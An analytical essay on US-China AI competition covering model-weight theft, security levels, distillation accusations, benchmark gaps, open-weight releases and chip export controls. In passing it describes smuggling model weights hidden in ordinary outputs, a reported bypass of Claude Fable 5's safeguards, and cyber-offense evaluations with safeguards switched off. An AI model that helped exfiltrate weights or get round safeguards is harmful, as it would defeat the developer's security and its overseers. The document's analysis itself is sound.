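China has made faster progress since then than the Gillis' account of its troubles might suggest. It now has a large fleet of J-20s, and in September 2025 it showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, taking off from an aircraft carrier. Photographs of two new tailless Chinese jets, a shape that is harder for radar to detect, appeared in December 2024. The Pentagon, in a report covered by FlightGlobal, calls them "sixth-generation" aircraft, a generation beyond the F-22, and estimates they could be in service by 2035. A former intelligence analyst writing for the Lowy Institute could not remember a more dramatic year for Chinese military developments than 2025, and thinks outsiders have generally underestimated the pace.

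The United States is probably still ahead, since its air force revealed in 2020 that it had already flown a full-scale prototype of its next fighter. The larger of the new Chinese jets has three engines, which could mean that China still can't get enough thrust from two, or just that the plane is big. It is not an obvious copy of any American aircraft. The Gillis argued that China could not catch up cheaply and quickly by copying, but they said explicitly that they did not think it was bound to fail. The effort took China more than twenty years, and it spent some $22 billion on engines alone between 2010 and 2015, which fits their argument. But by 2025 China had gained the kind of experience that they said it could not steal, so anyone who concluded from their article that the American lead in fighters was safe for decades was probably wrong.

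### Stealing an AI model

Stealing an AI model's weights, unlike stealing the plans for a fighter, gives the thief a finished product with nothing left to manufacture. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Given suitable chips and software, the copy works exactly as well as the original. The Gillis' argument about complexity therefore hardly applies to the theft of a model, though it still applies to fitting the model into a weapon.

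A state that stole a model's weights would still need enough compute to run the model for many users or on many tasks at once. American firms have a much larger share of the world's compute than Chinese firms, so they could run far more copies. The weights also do not show how the developer chose the training data, fixed failed runs, or decided which experiments were worth doing. A rival with strong engineers could learn a lot by studying the model, but a rival without them might soon have only an outdated model.

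*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The immediate gain cannot exceed the lead. A rival eight months behind saves about eight months by stealing the leader's best model, and starts to fall behind again as soon as the leader releases a better one.

A stolen AI model that can do AI research might do much of the work of the researchers the thief lacks, and so make up for some of the tacit knowledge the thief could not take. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is written mainly for a laboratory that is close to fully automating its research. At that point, its model may be worth more for internal research than for serving customers, and other states have the strongest reason to steal it. The standard also covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, and the model's outputs, which a rival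 could use for distillation.

The best-known criminal case involves designs rather than model weights. In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, then a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files could have helped a company plan an AI data centre, but it would still have had to get the chips made, whereas weights stolen from a leading model would have been ready to use.

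### How well companies guard their models

In 2024, RAND published a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its model weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises the levels.

| Security level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
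| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most of those powers' top-priority operations |

The last two levels differ greatly. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with skills years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access to systems a state has built over decades.

Companies' public commitments mostly fall well short of protecting a model against a state that sets out to steal it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models, which covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not states that target a particular model. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard for those states, especially if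 AI progress accelerated dramatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varied across the industry and might be too weak against sophisticated attackers, and that some developers had made no public commitments at all.

The same report identified no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights by December 2025. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and has every reason not to publish the copy. At Los Alamos, security officers listened to phone calls and read the mail, yet as Wellerstein notes, they did not catch a single spy there. Historians identified one of those spies, Seborer, only in 2019.

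A company that cannot prevent theft can still slow it down. At a gigabit per second, a terabyte of model weights takes a little over two hours to send. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checks on a model's outputs that would slow the smuggling of weights hidden in ordinary answers, so that a theft that now takes minutes or hours would take days or years. If a company replaces its best model every few months, a thief who needs a year will get an outdated one, though it may still be good enough to help build a better model.

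## How the gap between American and Chinese AI is measured and narrowed

How much China could gain by stealing or copying an American AI model depends on how far behind China is, and experts disagree about that. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and it published the model's 2.8 trillion weights later that month. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind. On 31 July, Chris McGuire still put the gap at six to eight months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

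### What "months behind" means

Most estimates of the gap are backward-looking and give the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best one today. A forward-looking estimate forecasts how long the follower will need to match the leader's current best model. The two differ when the countries progress at different speeds. Suppose the follower is six points behind on some scale, and the leader gains two points a month while the follower gains one. The backward-looking estimate is then three months, and the forward-looking estimate is six.

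Other estimates give the gap only in points on an index that combines many tests. News reports often turn this into a percentage, which can mislead because the index's zero may be arbitrary. For example, a model with 158 points is 3 percent behind one with 163, but if 100 were subtracted from every score, the same five-point gap would be 8 percent.

Companies can also train a model to do well on published tests, either deliberately or accidentally, because the questions have spread across the web. The blogger gleech suggests in *The best Chinese LLMs offer* that Chinese models may cope less well with unfamiliar tasks, citing 01.AI's Yi model, which did worse on fresh questions. Tests with secret questions are harder to train for, but they are also harder for outsiders to check.

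Finally, the leader may be using a better model than it sells. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, compared an earlier Moonshot model from April with a Claude model from February. The gap between their release dates seemed to be under two months, but the commenter thought it was about six months if Mythos was counted. The gap to unreleased models matters most if AI is speeding up AI research, because developers use their best systems for that first. It doesn't matter for hospitals and factories, which can't use those models.

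### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The blogger scaling01 (2026) compared the two models in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 at making attractive web pages and on 12 of the 35 tests whose results Moonshot published. But those 35 tests did not cover cybersecurity or include a demanding test of mathematics.

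| Measure | How far behind Kimi K3 was |
|---|---|
| Release date, compared with Claude Fable 5 | 37 days |
| Time since an American model had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
| Time since an American model had the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Still behind a seven-month-old model |
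| Forecast time for a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview, counted from April 2026 | 8.6 to 11 months |

The last row uses Mythos Preview because scaling01 had estimated its level for the forecast. That level is close to Fable 5's, and the blogger thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos.

The two indexes differ mainly in the skills they weight most heavily. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, chose its index's weights by hand, and in July it gave 58 percent of the weight to agents and fairly short coding problems, which Chinese developers do well at. The Epoch index covers a wider range and adjusts for the difficulty of each test, so it is the better guide to general capability, though the Artificial Analysis index may be better for judging everyday usefulness.

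UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested only hacking. In one test, Kimi K3 had to write a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

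These results are preliminary and cover only cybersecurity. McGuire interprets them as a gap of about six months, but the assessment gives no figure in months. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from the models.

### The gap since 2025

*Epoch Capabilities Index*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a single scale for comparing models over time. The method comes from the statistics used to score school exams. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope s, which measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))). A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the slope were 0.2, a model five points above that difficulty would score 73 percent. Epoch AI finds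 the values of C, D and s that best fit all the published results together.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a Washington think tank that campaigns for American leadership in technology, uses the index to trace the gap between American and Chinese AI.

| Date | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI's o1, about 142 | DeepSeek-R1, about 139 | About 3 |
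| November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about 154 | Kimi K2 Thinking, about 145 | About 9 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 163 | Kimi K3, 158 | 5 |

Old scores can change when Epoch AI adds new results. In a later version of its data, the gap in November 2025 is 7 points rather than 9. The gap also changes abruptly with each release. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out on 6 November 2025, it was about four points behind the best American model. Twelve days later, Gemini 3 Pro added almost three points to the gap. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the best Chinese model went from about nine points behind Fable 5 to about five in a day.

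An average over a longer period is less sensitive to such timing. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Kimi K3's lag of four to five months was therefore short for a Chinese model but within the earlier range.

Later estimates disagree. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. But Kimi K3, which ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July, had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

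By 8 December American companies held all of the top ten places. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). In January the gap had been four points. Part of the change came from a new version of the index, which gives unpublished questions 60 percent of the weight. Newer American models also widened the gap, from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

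This is the newest estimate, and the extra weight on secret questions makes it harder to game. But it is based on only one index, which heavily emphasizes agents. Using the trend up to July, scaling01 had projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on this index in late 2027. Five months later, that looked much less likely.

### Home-grown and foreign sources of progress

Chinese companies have made progress in AI with resources from both home and abroad. Where the resources come from matters to American policy because the United States can hope to restrict only those from abroad.

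Engineering is probably the most important home-grown way Chinese companies narrow the gap. In a single year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Companies with so much less compute cannot run as many experiments or train such large models, so they have to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests by doing this.

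China also has many teams with the skill to do this. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of companies making competitive models. If one fails, others can take its place. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) came out of Tsinghua University, and DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. Some companies have data that American developers lack. ByteDance, for example, makes one of the best video generators and runs some of the world's largest video apps. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, which shows that a competitive model can be built without American hardware. But most of China's leading developers still depend on foreign chips.

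Besides those chips and distillation, Chinese developers have used foreign research, models and education. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Meta later released the weights of its Llama models, which gave developers everywhere a model to study and modify. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University.

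The sources are hard to separate in Yang's case, because the training was American and the company is Chinese. They are also hard to separate when an efficient Chinese training method improves on a published American one. American restrictions would come too late to remove knowledge that Chinese engineers already have.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a model called the student learns from a stronger model called the teacher. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might give "Canberra" 96 percent and "Sydney" 3 percent. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce these probabilities, so it learns both the right answer and which wrong answer is most plausible.

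A company that sells access to a model usually gives customers only the text the model produces. A rival can still send the model many prompts and train its own model, called the student, on the answers. For each token in an answer, training slightly adjusts the student's weights to make that token more likely after the words before it. If the answer includes the steps of a calculation or the commands an agent used to fix a program, the student learns to imitate the method as well as the result. The rival can also use the original model to grade the student's attempts, and train the student to earn better grades.

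Distillation can save a developer a great deal of work. The developer needs fewer experts to write good examples, and does not have to discover by trial and error what a good answer to a difficult request looks like. McGuire says that it lets companies recover a significant part of an enormously expensive training process at almost no cost.

The student does not receive the teacher's weights, however, and must already be a capable model. Its developer must first train it on trillions of tokens, which takes chips, data and skilled engineers. The student learns little from the teacher about subjects the prompts didn't cover, and it may copy the teacher's mistakes. Like a thief who steals weights, the developer gets no chips and little of the tacit knowledge needed to overtake the teacher's makers.

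### The accusations against Chinese companies

Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. SCSP attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic cited about 49,000 accounts across its disclosures in February and June 2026. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

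These are Anthropic's own counts, and they cover different periods. The exchanges it attributes to Alibaba took place between 22 April and 5 June 2026, at an average of about 640,000 a day. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 58 billion tokens, which is under one percent of the text developers use to train a large model from scratch. A small amount of carefully chosen text can still matter greatly in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and act as an agent. Anthropic says the operators were after these abilities.

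On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has called the practice intellectual property theft. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models.

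Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). It is a standard technique, but their defense does not address the charge that companies used false accounts to get the model outputs.

Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation had helped. An unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

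### Why converging scores do not settle the question

Chinese scores would rise quickly if companies were distilling American models, if they were training for popular tests, or if following was easier than leading. Several of these may be happening at the same company.

scaling01 tried to find out when large-scale distillation began by looking for the point at which Chinese companies started to improve faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. This had happened by some time between August and October 2025. The blogger warned that the comparison used the two fastest-improving Chinese companies and that there were other explanations for the change. The Epoch index makes the dating look even less reliable, since the gap there was wider in November 2025 than it had been in January.

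The gap on that index narrowed most between September 2023 and January 2025, when SCSP shows it falling from about 26 points to about 3. That period ended more than a year before Anthropic's first disclosure. Chinese companies may have distilled other models during those years, but the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in 2026 cannot explain the drop.

The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how well the resulting model performs. Anthropic attributed over eight times as many to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max on the Epoch index. One good set of prompts may improve a model more than many repetitive ones, and Anthropic may not have found every account.

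McGuire points out that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes like Claude Fable. This is reasonable evidence that its training data contained text from Claude. Some of that text could have come from web pages, where people have posted huge numbers of chatbot answers. These similarities also don't show how much worse Kimi K3 would have been without Claude's text.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests in its headline that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws. That would make sense if the public versions of American models refused to write such attacks, because a model trained on their answers would have no examples to imitate. But Kimi K3 would show the same weakness if Chinese models were simply further behind on the hardest tasks.

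To test how much distillation helped, a developer would need to train the same model with and without the teacher model's outputs and compare the scores. Only the Chinese developers could do this for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result. The evidence supports the view that distillation helped, particularly with coding and agents, but does not show that it was the main cause.

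### Publishing the weights

Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, which is an extremely fast form of diffusion. A foreign government that could never have trained Moonshot's Kimi K3 can download it on the day of its release, and so can an American competitor. Moonshot cannot withdraw those copies or stop people from removing their safeguards.

Open-weight models reduce the value of a lead over countries that develop no frontier models of their own. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the Epoch AI index. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The United States may therefore be many years ahead of a smaller country in its ability to build AI, but only a few months ahead in the models each can use.

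The smaller country still needs chips to run the model. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of about ten Nvidia B300 chips, and answering questions would take more. McGuire notes that nearly all suitable cloud chips come from American companies. A country with few of these chips can nearly match the leader's capability and still be far behind in deployment.

Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Customers may hesitate to pay for a model that is second best, or to send private data to China. If they can download the model, they can try it for free and keep their data on their own computers. A company short of chips also benefits when others provide the computing power. Wide use also suits Chinese policymakers, whose goal, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, is to use AI to improve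 many industries rather than to reach AGI.

Releasing models openly also helps Chinese companies catch up with one another. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem reports that people in the Chinese industry said DeepSeek's open base model gave other companies a starting point. But a company with a model good enough to sell has more reason to keep it closed. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, yet Epoch AI lists the larger Qwen3-Max as available only through Alibaba's service.

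In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, arguing that these would push innovation abroad. US restrictions would not stop Chinese developers from releasing such models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. This lag gives defenders time to use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. UK AISI cautioned that open models might take longer to match the latest jump in closed models' hacking ability.

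## Secrecy and export controls: can a leader slow the spread?

A leading state that wants to stay ahead can keep its knowledge secret or refuse to sell the goods that others need. Once a rival learns a secret design, the leader cannot take that knowledge back. An export control is a law that forbids companies to send certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. It remains useful even after some goods get through, because a rival that smuggles in a hundred banned machines will still find it harder to get more.

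An export control works only if the product has few suppliers and no good substitute, officials can track shipments, and the other countries that make the product agree not to sell it. AI chips meet most of these conditions unusually well. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. But shipments are hard to track because a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars fits in a crate.

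### Two earlier attempts

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made it a crime to share nuclear weapons information with other countries, including Britain. British scientists had helped design the bomb at Los Alamos, and President Roosevelt had secretly promised continued cooperation after the war. In January 1947, Britain decided to build a bomb alone. It had scientists who knew how the American bomb worked, but it had to build reactors to make the plutonium. It tested its first bomb in October 1952.

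The McMahon Act of 1946 came too late to keep the design of the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union, whose spies had already delivered it. The Act probably delayed Britain's bomb somewhat, though building the reactors would have taken years in any case. The United States resumed full cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and needed the secrets less.

The Americans and British also tried to keep uranium from other countries. From 1944 they bought up most of the high-grade ore then known, chiefly from the Belgian Congo. The Soviet Union instead mined poorer ore in Central Asia and Eastern Europe, which was expensive but adequate because its government was willing to pay.

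From 1949 to 1994 the United States, Japan and most members of NATO coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which kept lists of goods that members should not sell to the Soviet bloc. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) found that the allies soon tired of a broad embargo meant to weaken the Soviet economy, but cooperated better on a narrow list of goods with military uses.

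It is hard to tell how much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union. Soviet computers stayed years behind Western ones, as one would expect if the controls worked, but Soviet factories also had little reason to innovate. The costs are a bit clearer. In 1987, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences published an estimate that export controls had cost the American economy about $9 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985.

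A single company could also undermine the members' export controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan secretly sold the Soviet Union the precision milling machines it lacked for making quiet submarine propellers. The effect of the sale is uncertain, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

### The chip controls since 2022

The current American controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, started to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. BIS has changed the rules repeatedly since then.

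| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for top chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | New limits that also cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just within the old ones |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI chip, and on more equipment |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system for chips and the first control on model weights, which the Trump administration declined to enforce |
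| January 2026 | Easier licences for some older chips, such as the H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

The United States also claims authority over many chips made abroad, on the grounds that their makers use American technology. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. Like CoCom, the arrangement depends on allies giving up sales.

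### How a shortage of chips limits training and use

A developer needs tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, and more to serve its customers. Within four days of announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei is therefore adding less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. If it could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around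 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They used satellite photographs of the rooftop cooling equipment to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2, so the gap is large even at the top of the range.

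The comparison matters most for training a single very large model, since a country can spread other work over many smaller sites. It also overstates what Chinese industry can make on its own. Nearly all the chips at Horinger are Ascend 910Cs, and according to Epoch AI, engineers who took a 910C apart found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts in large quantities.

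### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about eight times the capacity of Horinger and a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of about 2.7 million, including computing power that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. The smuggled share of that total would be closer to a quarter.

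Mismatched trade statistics may be another sign of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap could also arise because countries record goods in transit in different ways.

Some of the banned chips may be going to China's best-known developers. Bloomberg obtained documents that appear to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips inside China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, which is useful for running models but far too few to train a frontier model.

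The controls therefore leak badly, but they have not failed. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's total, the share would be about 8 percent.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips in other countries that they were not allowed to buy. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put this rented computing power at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, more than Huawei will produce in the year. It projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

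Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

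According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that also accounts for the precision of the calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so around 760 of them reach the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

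Unless the buyer is American, BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of smuggling high. The limits on renting do not apply to systems that recommend products or posts on commercial websites. That exemption could be hard to police, because a customer can use the same chips to train a language model.

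Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. People familiar with the company told reporters that it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) also reports that Z.AI (Zhipu) missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new rule could delay that model into 2027.

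If Moonshot's forecast is right, its lag could grow quickly. Suppose it starts six months behind the American leader and each release is as big an improvement as before. With releases half as frequent, it makes only one year's worth of progress in two years and ends up 18 months behind. The lag would grow less if Moonshot used the longer intervals to make bigger improvements. Z.AI has already tried to get better performance from a smaller model. In November it released one with 750 billion parameters (another word for weights), and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

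These early reports come from unnamed people, and a company might exaggerate the rule's effects to get it relaxed or to excuse a late product. BIS can also grant licences, so Moonshot may not lose all its access.

### Export controls on a model

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that on 12 June the company received an order to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic responded by switching off the models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of this kind of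 export control.

The government's concern was misuse. MLex (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the method exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company in a letter that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

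The episode shows that controlling a model differs from controlling a chip. Nobody can recall a chip that has reached a warehouse in Shenzhen, but a company that runs its model on its own computers can cut off all its users in an evening. It cannot easily cut off only users of certain nationalities, because it does not know the nationality of its hundreds of millions of users. An order like this would achieve little against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

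Eighteen days was too short to show whether withholding a model slows a rival. It might, since a Chinese company needs access to a model to distil it or write code with it. But the developer would lose its foreign customers for as long as the order lasted. The government could instead try to control the export of weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) did this for the most advanced closed models, but BIS formally removed the control in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted chip rental.

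### The case that controls backfire

A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and so helps to pay for the industry that the United States wants to hold back. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes how Huawei needed a leading AI developer to prove that its chips worked, while DeepSeek needed computing power for its models that it could not buy. DeepSeek's engineers adapted their software to Huawei's Ascend chips and published much of that work on 30 September 2026. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027.

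TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has since released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on these chips. One of the main reasons developers stay with Nvidia is that they have spent years writing software for its chips and would have to redo much of that work to switch. The controls gave DeepSeek a reason to do that work anyway, and other Chinese companies can now use the results for free.

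Huawei is also more competitive at running models than its total output suggests. The speed at which a model generates text is often limited by how fast the chip can move data from memory. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, a plausible guess, it moves as much data per dollar as a $40,000 B300. The B300 can do more than three times as many calculations per dollar, which matters more in training.

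American companies lose sales, too. Nvidia's revenue from the H20, a chip designed for China, fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, and it sold none in China that quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The United States may also lose influence. A foreign hospital that depended on Claude Fable 5 in June has reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule before it took effect.

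Supporters of the controls answer that selling chips would help China far more than withholding them does. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would add 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China in 2026, and that unrestricted H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. These figures are good evidence of what the controls withhold now, but they do not count any boost the controls may give Chinese chipmaking later.

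### Delay or acceleration

Export controls could slow China now but strengthen it later. Restrictions on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's chips, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment limit how many Huawei can make.

The controls accelerated Chinese chipmaking only if it improved faster after October 2022 than it would have without them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out that China's chip programme began years before the AI boom, so the programme's existence is little evidence that the controls sped it up. Huawei's output is nearly doubling in 2026, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million, but much of this depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year. Continued rapid growth in 2027 without smuggled parts would be much stronger evidence.

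Relaxing the US controls also tests whether they are the main reason that Chinese companies buy from Huawei. If they are, Huawei's orders should fall when those companies can get Nvidia chips again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this test possible by easing licences for chips like the H200. But Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, when Washington allowed its sale. If China's government will protect Huawei's market whatever the United States does, lifting the controls would not remove the pressure to buy Chinese chips.

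The best evidence on delay would come from comparing Chinese developers with one another. Moonshot depends on rented foreign chips, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's. If Moonshot's releases slow in 2027 and DeepSeek's do not, the remote-access rule is a likely cause. If both slow equally, better defences against distillation might explain it.

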